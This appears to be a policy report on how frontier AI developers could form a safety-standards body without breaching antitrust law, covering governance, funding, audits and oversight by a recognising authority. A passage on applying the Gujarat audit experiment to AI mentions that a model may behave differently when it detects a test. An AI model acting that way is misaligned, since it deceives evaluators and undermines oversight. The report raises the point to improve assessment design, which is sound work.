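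Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, with no formal enforcement mechanism. A voluntary accord cannot suspend the Sherman Act, so companies that discuss release dates at these meetings would face the same antitrust risk as if they had met in private.

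### Lawful routes in the United States

An association can avoid many problems through careful design. Gavoor recommends transparent procedures, due process and tight limits on shared information. For the five, that would mean hiring independent staff to receive each developer's results and keep them from the other developers. The association would open its tests to non-members on equal terms, and each developer would set its own release dates. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests.

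The National Cooperative Research and Production Act adds partial protection for joint research and some standards work. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the projects it covers. If the participants notify the government within 90 days of their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. A standards organisation can also qualify for this limit on damages, but the limit does not extend to the companies on its committees.

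For more certainty, the association could describe its plan to the Justice Department in writing before starting and ask for a business review letter. The department could reply that it had no present intention to sue, as it did in 2000 when the Electric Power Research Institute wanted to help energy companies exchange information about cyber threats. The procedure was still available in autumn 2026, and the FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Customers and states could still sue after a favorable reply, although a court may find the agency's view persuasive.

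Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers companies a stronger legal defence. If the President or a delegated official finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The government publishes notice of the meetings and supervises them. Companies then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for acts within the agreement, but not for acts they took in order to violate antitrust law.

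The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The section could probably also cover joint work to stop AI models from helping attackers disable the power grid. Whether it could cover a general slowdown is much less clear, since officials would have to explain how slower American development helped national defence. An agreement under it lasts at most five years unless the government renews it.

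Congress could also exempt some cooperation from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange cyber threat information for defensive purposes without violating antitrust law. Congress set the Act to expire in September 2025, so companies relying on it need to check that it is still in force. A similar law for AI could protect incident reports and joint testing while leaving agreements on prices and release dates subject to antitrust law.

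| Route | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Careful design | Reduces the chance of a violation | Anyone can still sue |
| Notification under the research statute | Automatic condemnation and triple damages | Suits under the rule of reason for actual loss |
| Business review letter | A likely Justice Department suit over the plan described | Suits by states and private plaintiffs; a change of view by the department |
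| Section 708 agreement | Federal and state antitrust claims, including private suits | Acts outside the agreement; foreign competition law |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever claims Congress specifies | Everything else; foreign competition law |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those it quoted anonymously opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That is a good reason to begin with a business review letter for a common test. Such a letter would be a weak basis for a joint slowdown, because disappointed customers could still sue for triple damages.

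### European law and the public interest

Article 101, one of the EU's main competition rules, prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. European judges have more room than American ones to consider a public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), it applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules that two long-distance swimmers had challenged. Under this reasoning, a rule can fall outside Article 101 if it pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest, the restriction is inherent in pursuing that aim, and the rule goes no further than necessary.

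Two judgments of 21 December 2023 narrowed this exception. In *International Skating Union v Commission*, two Dutch speed skaters complained about rules that threatened them with lifetime bans for entering competitions the Union had not authorised. In *European Superleague Company v FIFA and UEFA*, football authorities had threatened clubs and players over a planned breakaway league. In both cases, organisations that ran their own competitions also decided whether others could run competitions.

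The Court of Justice held that such a power needs transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory criteria that a court can effectively review. Penalties must meet similar conditions and be proportionate. The court also held that the *Wouters* exception does not cover conduct that by its very nature harms competition. Companies that engage in such conduct must meet the stricter conditions in Article 101(3). They must prove that the agreement brings real benefits, that users get a fair share of them, that every restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains.

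An association of five developers that could keep a sixth company's model off the market would have the same conflict of interest as the skating federation. It should publish its pass marks before anyone takes the test, apply them to its founders too, and let a rejected company go to court. An agreement among the developers to delay releasing models is harder to justify. Judges might well consider it harmful by nature, and the developers would then need evidence that users gained more from the added safety than they lost by waiting.

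Competitors run considerably less risk of breaching competition law if the standard they set is open. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, standard-setting normally falls outside Article 101 if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access to the standard is on fair terms. Huijts similarly concludes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they do not hinder companies from entering the market or expanding.

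### The charge that the large laboratories are forming a cartel

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow frontier development. His proposal included coordinated limits, and he acknowledged that some might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

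Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied the next day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused the largest American laboratories of using fear to win control over the rules and the speed of progress. He called the result "a cartel by any other name". His main precedent was the SEC's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating agencies for its capital rules without publishing criteria for others to qualify. In 2000 there were still three, and they later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities.

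Gomez competes with the companies he criticised, so he has a commercial reason to oppose their plan. His example is still a good warning about closed recognition, although mergers also kept the number of agencies low. It is less persuasive against a common test with published criteria that Cohere could use on equal terms. He also wants governments to lead, and told a conference in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

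Supporters of coordination reply that competition is part of the danger. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Altman acknowledged public fear that rivalry between companies and countries might sideline safety. He said the industry should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperation among airlines.

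The airline comparison supports sharing information about accidents, which antitrust law mostly allows already, but it does little to support a joint timetable. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. His argument underestimates competitive pressure, since a company that delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. But a government rule binding every developer would remove that disadvantage without letting a few rivals write the terms.

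### Requests for clearance up to December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the American agencies nor the European Commission had announced a decision to clear or refuse any cooperation on AI safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had said in September that he would be deeply sceptical of such requests, because regulation combined with an exemption looked like a way to keep competitors out.

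Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion. On 17 September he said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The two agencies were also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had withdrawn the 2000 version in December 2024. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on AI, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as advice to companies on using AI within existing law.

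A European Commission spokesman said on 14 September that he knew of no contact from Anthropic about its proposal. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* adds that the Commission would not hold such bilateral talks, while Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reports only that the Commission would not comment on them.

Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed a lawsuit within ten days of Amodei's essay, without waiting for the agencies. They claimed that four AI companies' public agreement to slow down was an illegal pact that shortchanged paying customers. The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, because companies do not violate section 1 by separately deciding to slow down or by praising the same essay.

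## Securing independence in the body's board, staff and funding

In the boiler-code case, two committee volunteers were able to use a safety standard against a competitor. The five developers can reduce that danger, and the antitrust liability it brings, by giving up control of the association they founded. The association's independence depends on who chooses the directors and can dismiss them, where the staff used to work and hope to work next, and who could cut off the money. Calling it independent in the charter is not enough. Even a body with an excellent board may be unable to operate without its largest member's money.

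### Who counts as independent

FINRA has 22 governors: 10 from the industry, 11 who represent the public, and the chief executive. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization. The rule covers only current ties, so people who spent their careers in the industry can qualify. In summer 2026 the public governors included a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC's trading division. The one who came closest to representing investors was the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund.

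PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, from an association of lawyers who represent investors in claims against brokers, argues that public governors who share the industry's outlook provide "only a veneer of investor protection". These lawyers have an interest in a tougher board, but they are right that a ban on business ties cannot screen out a shared outlook. The board still needs some members who know the industry, because without them it could not check what the staff told it.

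The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act is stricter, barring as directors people with a financial interest in covered horses, anyone who works for or does business with them, and their immediate families. Even the four industry members must meet this rule, so they have experience of racing but no current stake in it.

An AI body should copy the stricter rule and extend it to shares. A former employee of a frontier developer may hold shares worth far more than any director's fee, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The rule should also cover research grants, consulting work and free access to models, because many academics who study AI safety receive at least one of these from a developer.

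### When industry governors can block a rule

FINRA's board decides by majority vote, and governors cannot vote by proxy. If all 22 governors attend, a rule needs 12 votes. The 11 public governors and the chief executive have exactly enough votes to pass a rule that all ten industry governors oppose. If one of those 12 sides with the industry, the vote is tied 11 to 11 and the rule fails.

Absences can also change the result. If two public governors miss the meeting, the ten industry governors can block a rule on their own by forcing a tie. If three are absent, the industry governors outnumber everyone else present by ten to nine and can pass a rule on their own. FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote* requires a majority of the board and at least half of the public governors to be present, so a meeting can go ahead with only six of the 11 public governors.

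The margin was wider in 2024, when FINRA had 12 public governors on a board of 23, enough to pass a rule with no other support. Thomas still uses the 2024 figure. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) puts the permitted size of the board at 22 to 25, with ten industry seats, so FINRA could have as many as 14 public governors.

The table below compares four boards, assuming that everyone present votes and a simple majority decides.

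| Board | Seats | Industry seats | Other seats | What the industry needs to block a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 22 | 10 | 11 public, 1 chief executive | One ally, or two absent public governors |
| Horseracing Authority | 9 | 4 | 5 independent | One ally, or one absent independent member |
| NERC | 12 | None | 11 independent, 1 chief executive | It has no votes on the board |
| ReliabilityFirst | 15 voting | 8 | 3 at-large, 4 independent | Nothing more, if its eight directors agree |

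The agenda in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) included a proposal to reduce the board to 11 trustees.

ReliabilityFirst, which monitors part of the eastern US grid on NERC's behalf, looks like the weakest of the four. Its *Notice of Industry Sector Elections* (2026) says that its eight industry directors come from six sectors, including power suppliers, transmission companies and small, medium and large retail utilities. Companies that sell power and companies that buy it often want different rules, so the eight will rarely all vote together. Five frontier developers have more in common. Each might favor a test that a rival would do badly on, but easier tests would save them all money.

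Thomas recommends that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. That margin is too small, because with a lead of two, the absence of two independents produces a tie. A board of four industry members and nine independents would be much safer, since five independents would have to be absent before the industry could block a rule alone.

A charter can also give a minority of the board a veto by requiring a supermajority. If FINRA's board needed a two-thirds vote to adopt a rule, eight of its 22 governors could block it.

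### Who chooses the directors and who can remove them

FINRA's member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and candidates can get on the ballot by petition. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from names its nominating committee proposes. PIABA notes that this committee needs only as many public governors as industry ones. If the numbers are equal, one public governor who votes with the industry governors can decide who the next public governors will be.

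At NERC, a committee representing the members elects the independent trustees, so the people who regulate the companies are chosen mostly by those companies. In horse racing, a nominating committee of seven people from outside the sport picked the first directors. An AI body needs outsiders most in the selection of its first board, because the founders would otherwise appoint the people who appoint everyone else.

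Thomas suggests that each new independent governor should need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a separate majority of the independent ones, and that the supervising agency should have a veto. Companies would find it harder to dismiss a board chosen this way as hostile. But the plan would also let the industry reject anyone likely to be strict, which seems to outweigh the benefit. The industry could instead comment on candidates without having a veto.

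FINRA's governors serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row. A governor who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy the people who decide on it. Thomas wants staggered terms of more than four years, so that one President cannot outlast the whole board. Making those terms six years and non-renewable would meet that aim and also remove the hope of reappointment.

According to Mondaq's *FINRA proposes amendments to by laws on NAC member removal*, FINRA's board can remove a governor for any cause that affects FINRA's best interests, and it is the sole judge of whether the cause is sufficient. A majority could use such a broad power to remove an awkward colleague. Thomas would also let only the board remove its members, to protect them from the President. That protection makes the arrangement harder to defend constitutionally, because American courts treat an agency's power to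 remove directors as evidence that the private body is subordinate. A fair compromise would let the agency remove a director only for misconduct defined in the statute, after a hearing and with a right of appeal to a court.

An AI body should have an independent chair, as the horse racing statute requires. At FINRA, the chair can put matters on the board's agenda. FINRA announced in July 2026 that the board had re-elected Scott Curtis as chair. Curtis is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial.

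### Committees below the board

NERC's board of trustees has no industry members, but industry experts write NERC's standards. *Nominations and Elections* describes a Standards Committee with two members from each of ten segments, such as transmission owners and grid operators. A draft standard normally needs two-thirds of a weighted vote across the segments before it goes to the board, so companies with no seats on the board can still block it.

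RTO Insider's *NERC Board of Trustees* reports that the trustees invoked section 321 of NERC's rules to shorten the usual process for a cold-weather standard, then sent the standard to FERC. An AI body that relies on its members' engineers to draft tests needs the same power, so that its independent board can act when members don't want to finish a draft.

### Staff who can afford to disagree with a developer

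Thomas puts the cost of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A body with 50 of them would spend about $50 million a year on their pay alone. If it pays much less, it will attract people who want a few years' experience before joining a developer, and they will be reluctant to offend a future employer.

Secondments are cheaper and keep knowledge up to date. INPO borrows about a third of its nuclear inspectors from the industry, but a utility in Georgia does not compete with one in Illinois for customers. An engineer on loan from a frontier developer, by contrast, would be judging either a competitor or their own employer. Thomas would have seconded staff serve on the committees that draft rules, which is about as far as their role should go. They should not see another developer's results or vote on whether that developer passed.

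Staff may also leave to work for a developer. An accounting firm may not audit a US public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. An AI body might want to go further and forbid its testers to join a developer for a year after they resign. However, California law voids most contracts that restrict where people can work next, so a body in San Francisco probably could not enforce such a clause. Developers would risk breaking competition law, which covers agreements between employers, if they agreed not to hire the body's staff. The legislature would therefore have to impose the cooling-off period.

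A less drastic rule would leave everyone free to change jobs. When a tester joins a developer, the body could have someone else repeat the tests the tester ran on that developer's models in the previous year. The developer would then gain little from offering a job in return for a good result.

The people who write a test should not decide whether a developer has broken the rules, because they have reputations to protect and may blame the developer when the test is at fault. In Thomas's plan, technical staff design the tests while separate enforcement staff audit the developers, but the board both approves the rules and hears appeals under them. Britain's Takeover Panel separates rule-writing from appeals more fully by keeping members of its rule-writing committee off its appeal bodies.

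### Where the money comes from

Membership fees are the easiest income to start with. If the five developers split a $50 million budget equally, each pays $10 million, and any one of them can remove a fifth of the income by resigning. This may put pressure on the body even if no developer threatens to leave. The charter can reduce that pressure by requiring members to give two years' notice and pay fees throughout, and by requiring the body to build a reserve equal to a year's costs.

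When a statute sets the levy, firms can't threaten to withdraw their funding by resigning. The US body that writes accounting standards used to rely on sales of its publications and on donations, many from accounting firms and companies. After Enron collapsed, a Senate hearing in 2002 revealed that its auditor had once asked whether a gift to the international accounting body would bring access to its trustees. Later that year, Congress replaced the donations to the US body with a compulsory fee on companies that sell shares to the public.

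Under a levy, the pressure comes from whoever approves the budget. NERC consults the industry on its spending and then needs FERC's approval. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC's 2026 budget would rise by 4.3% and the charges that fund it by 4.9%, after a public comment period and talks with a group of members' representatives. Consultation is a useful check on waste, but it also gives companies a chance to limit the number of inspectors. Thomas, who proposes collecting the levy from computing providers, wants the statute to set a minimum as well as a maximum.

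Fines are a bad way to fund salaries, because a body that needs the money has a reason to find violations. The fines could instead go to the treasury or to people who have been harmed.

The riskiest arrangement is for each company to choose and pay its own assessor, as companies do with financial auditors. An assessor with five possible clients could lose a fifth of its business by failing one of them. Economists have tested arrangements in which the client neither chooses nor pays the assessor.

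### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began to require outside audits of polluting factories, but each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid.

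The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, published by a research network to which the economists belong, random assignment put 233 plants under a new audit system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random;
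- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, using the same technology and procedures;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the share was 59% in the repeat measurements.

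Under the new system, false reports that a plant complied fell by 80%, according to 3ie, which supported the study. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

Pollution from the plants then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to Duflo and colleagues, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28% and attributes it to the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be punished by the regulator if auditors reported their pollution accurately.

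The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so any one of them alone might account for most of the effect or very little of it. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but auditors may have improved that year because they had learned that the checks were real, not because of the bonus.

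Gujarat adopted much of the system for the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the officials choose them. Plants pay a fixed price. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection and bar auditors with family, financial or past consulting links to a project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

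### How far Gujarat's results apply to AI

The finding about incentives probably carries over well to AI. An AI assessor whose client can replace it has the same reason as an auditor in Surat to be lenient, and a developer has at least as much to gain from a result just below a danger threshold. The five developers could pay into a pool, let the association or a public agency assign the assessors, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

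The repeat measurements are harder to copy for models. Two engineers who put the same instrument in the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law limits that reading directly. Two teams that run the same test on a model may also agree, but the test can still miss what the model can do. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

The accuracy bonus is therefore dangerous in AI assessment. In Gujarat, it rewarded auditors for matching a trustworthy measurement. An AI assessor who found a dangerous ability that the second team missed would lose the bonus despite doing the better job. The pool could instead reward any finding that other experts reproduce.

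Random assignment also works less well when there are few auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, and a developer whose tester is picked at random from three of them could try to stay on good terms with all three. Random assignment would still help a little, but a scheme would have to rely more on central payment and repeat tests.

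The audits also had a regulator behind them. If nobody can act on a bad result, an honest report may change nothing.

### Interests that a board can miss

A board with an independent majority may protect the public from the five founders but still overlook people who have no contact with it. Small firms are the easiest to include. FINRA gives firms with 150 or fewer registered people three elected seats, the same number it gives large firms. A start-up that trains one frontier model would similarly need a seat filled by an election in which the five founders could not vote.

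Open-source developers are harder to represent, because many have no company or revenue, and some publish under a pseudonym. A charter that allocates votes by fees would leave them with none. The body's tests may also include requirements they cannot meet, such as monitoring every user, which is feasible for a company that runs its model on its own servers but impossible for someone who has published the weights. The body could require staff to publish an assessment of how each draft rule affects open models, and to answer objections in writing.

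NERC offers a useful precedent for representing ordinary users. Its technical committee has a seat for small electricity customers, which in 2026 went to someone from New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, a state office that represents customers. Few individuals have time to read technical standards, so it helps to fill the seat with an official whose job is to represent them. Large customers can represent themselves, and their two seats went to Google and an oil company.

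People who may be harmed by a model cannot elect a director, because nobody yet knows who they will be. If one director were appointed to represent them on a board of 13, the other 12 could outvote that director. A right to demand a review, like the one German youth welfare organisations have, would protect them better. The organisations holding this right would need a small budget for experts, since a hospital or a charity could not otherwise challenge a laboratory's test results.

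### A test for a proposed charter

A recognising authority could ask any applicant the eight questions below. It should refuse recognition if industry directors need only one other director's vote to block a rule, if losing one funder would severely weaken the body, or if companies choose their own assessors. It could give the applicant a year to correct any other faults.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
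|---|---|
| Can industry directors block a rule? | The voting and quorum rules, a vote count that allows for absences, and attendance records |
| Who chooses and removes the independent directors? | The nomination and removal clauses, and the name of whoever proposed each first director |
| Do the directors have ties to developers? | Signed declarations of shares, grants, consulting work, family links and jobs in the past three years |
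| Can staff afford to fail a developer's model? | Pay scales, shareholdings, secondment contracts, and a list of where former staff went |
| Do different people write tests and judge violations? | An organisation chart, the membership of the appeal panel, and records of who saw each result |
| Could the body survive the loss of its largest payer? | A three-year budget, each payer's share, the notice period and the size of the reserve |
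| Who assigns, pays and rechecks the assessors? | The assignment procedure, the fee schedule, and results from repeat tests |
| Can outsiders get a decision reviewed? | The complaints rules, the budget for outside experts, and the outcome of past complaints |

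## Checking a recognised body and withdrawing recognition

An AI body can answer all eight questions well when it applies and still grow lax a few years later. The recognising authority must therefore keep checking it and be able to withdraw recognition without ruining companies that relied on it in good faith.

### Whether outside oversight changes anything

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Partly because of Bhopal, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. One of the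 association's directors said it relied on persuasion without force, and it had not expelled any member for ignoring the codes by the time two economists studied it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

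Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme started, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox's study is fairly strong evidence that membership did not make companies improve faster. It does not establish that membership made them worse, because the difference in improvement stopped being statistically significant once the study controlled for lasting differences between companies. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and members may have made progress on things the data did not cover, such as preventing accidents.

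King and Lenox concluded that companies with poor records had joined for the good reputation but done little to earn it, and that "informed outsiders" may need to impose penalties. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

The two economists could compare members with non-members only because both had to report their emissions. An authority that recognises an AI body should collect incident reports from every developer, or it won't be able to make the same comparison.

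Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes companies keep a promise to police themselves. The study covered US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find, report and correct their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of violations were significantly less likely to keep it.

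The finding about threats complicates Ogus's point that self-regulators enforce their rules only when they fear public intervention. A threat may get a scheme started, but companies that join under threat may do the minimum afterwards. Regulators choose which facilities to watch, so some of the difference may come from the facilities themselves. Even so, the study suggests that an agency should keep its own inspectors after it recognises a private body.

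### What each tool can find

The table applies the usual tools to the five developers' association, on the assumption that a public agency has recognised it.

| Tool | Failure it can detect | How the failure can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | The association has stopped disciplining anyone, or members are leaving | The association writes the report |
| Access to files | A manager overruled an engineer who had failed a model | The files cover only what the engineers tested |
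| Repeat inspection | The association's testers missed a dangerous ability | The second team may use the same flawed method |
| Complaints from outsiders | A cleared model is causing harm that no member reported | Victims may not know that an AI model was involved |
| Time-limited approval | The tests have fallen behind the technology, without any single scandal | Officials may treat renewal as routine |
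| Conditions | The association cannot correct a known fault by a deadline | Officials may keep extending the deadline |
| Suspension | The same fault affects earlier clearances, which officials recheck during the pause | Members may press for a quick return before officials finish |
| Withdrawal | Some members held clearances that no other body will grant | The next body may be just as lenient |

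Conditions, suspension and withdrawal mainly correct faults that officials already know about. An agency whose only power is to withdraw recognition will seldom use it, because doing so would disrupt every member at once. Repeat inspection gives the best evidence but costs the most, as Medicare's checks on accredited hospitals show. A small agency could read all the files every year and repeat only the tests where a mistake would be most dangerous.

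### Children's privacy: one removal in two decades

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites and apps for children under 13 to tell parents what data they collect and to get parents' consent. It also lets industry groups and others run private "safe harbour" programmes. An approved programme protects companies that follow it from some or all enforcement.

The federal regulations (eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*) require an applicant to satisfy the FTC on three points. Its guidelines must protect children at least as well as the government's rule. It must review each member's practices at least once a year, and it must discipline members that break the guidelines, for example by publishing its action against them or compensating consumers. The FTC invites public comment and has 180 days to decide.

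A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with most of the federal rule. The FTC can still investigate the company, but must consider its record in the programme.

In 2012 the FTC approved a programme run by a company called Aristotle. In early 2021 it warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members enough, and found the reply inadequate. FTC staff then said they would recommend revocation. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and its members immediately became ineligible for favourable treatment. It was one of seven approved programmes and the first to lose its place in two decades. The FTC also pointed out a "clear conflict of interest" in letting website operators fund the organisations that police them.

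The FTC was poorly placed to know whether one removal in two decades meant that the programmes mostly did their job. Before 2025, a programme's annual report had to give only an aggregate summary of its assessments and did not have to name the members that had broken the guidelines. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, gives the example of Miniclip, a games company that one programme dropped in 2015 but that went on claiming membership until mid-2019. A public list of members would have let any parent or competitor expose the false claim. The delay also mattered because the FTC has only five years to seek civil penalties.

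The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) closed several of these gaps. Programmes must now name every member and certified service in their annual reports, and any member that has left. They must explain how they decide whether to discipline a member, attach complaints about violations, and disclose whether they sell members other services such as training. They must publish a list of members and certified services and update it every six months. From 2028, they must report every three years on the technology they use to assess members.

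The programmes objected mainly to the wider reviews. The 2025 rule makes explicit that each annual assessment must cover data security as well as privacy. One programme, kidSAFE, said this was beyond its competence and would force it to raise fees significantly. Another commenter predicted that the extra reporting would drive start-ups out. The FTC replied that small companies should be cheaper to review and that the reporting duties would cost little. The FTC is probably right about the reporting, but kidSAFE's admission is worrying because a body should not certify data security if it cannot assess it.

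A programme's annual report can still make it look better than it is. If the programme finds a fault and lets the member correct it without formal discipline, the report need not mention the fault, so a lenient programme may look the same as one whose members behave well. Programmes must keep the underlying assessments for at least three years, but the FTC sees them only if it asks. Programmes must also pass on the complaints they receive, but need not ask members for complaints sent to the members themselves.

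The FTC declined to make programmes publish their assessments, partly because it feared that programmes would then record fewer problems. Nuclear inspectors also argue that publication discourages candour. An AI authority could keep detailed test results confidential for this reason and still publish how many models failed, how many passed after changes, and how often a repeat test gave a different answer.

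### A college accreditor that lost recognition twice

American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges that a recognised accreditor has approved. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) once accredited hundreds of colleges, many run for profit, including Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS* reports that these two kept their accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and poor graduation rates. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT in 2016.

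On 22 September 2016, a senior official in the Department of Education decided to end ACICS's recognition (Cooley's *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS* (2016)). The Education Secretary, John King, rejected an appeal that December, and ACICS sued. A federal judge ordered the department to consider evidence it had left out, and in 2018 a new Secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored recognition.

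In January 2021, department staff recommended termination in four reports, and in June another senior official agreed, citing systemic failures (Bloomberg Government's *Accreditor of Defunct Colleges Draws Closer to Biden Termination*). ACICS appealed again, which suspended the decision for more than a year while it kept operating. Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejected the appeal on 19 August 2022. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with the criteria, but chose to dissolve rather than go back to court.

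A Democratic administration ended recognition, a Republican one restored it, and another Democratic one ended it again nearly six years after the first decision. Both ACICS and its critics could therefore blame politics for the decisions they disliked. Decisions about an AI body would face the same suspicion if the President could dismiss the officials supervising it. Written criteria and published staff recommendations help a little, because outsiders can see when a political appointee departs from them.

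By the time of the final decision, ACICS accredited only 27 colleges with a total of 3,800 students, according to the department's figures in Ferguson (2022). ACICS counted 44 institutions, perhaps because it included some that did not receive federal student aid. The other colleges it had once accredited had moved to new accreditors or closed.

The department let the remaining colleges keep federal aid for up to 18 months while they looked for another accreditor. They had ten days to accept its conditions. India Education Diary, in what appears to be the text of the department's announcement, lists what they had to do:

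- plan how their students could finish if the college closed;
- warn students that they might lose federal aid;
- refuse new students who could not finish within the 18 months;
- stop adding programmes or locations eligible for federal aid;
- send the department a list of students every month, with a plan for keeping records;
- post a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, against losses to taxpayers.

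These conditions are sensible because they keep the problem from growing while existing students finish, but they did not cover every consequence. The department had to write separately to state authorities and other accreditors, whose own licences and approvals might depend on ACICS accreditation. eLaw Immigration's *Impact of the Termination of ACICS Accreditation* explains that some foreign students' and workers' immigration status also depended on it. Before an authority withdraws recognition from an AI body, it should find out which insurers, customers and foreign regulators rely on the body's certificates.

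### What a certifier has to look for

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that surgeons used in many countries. Under EU law it could sell them only with the approval of a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has designated. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone.

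Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and a declaration that it would have to cover any future losses. She argued that TÜV Rheinland had not inspected PIP properly (Bristows, *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

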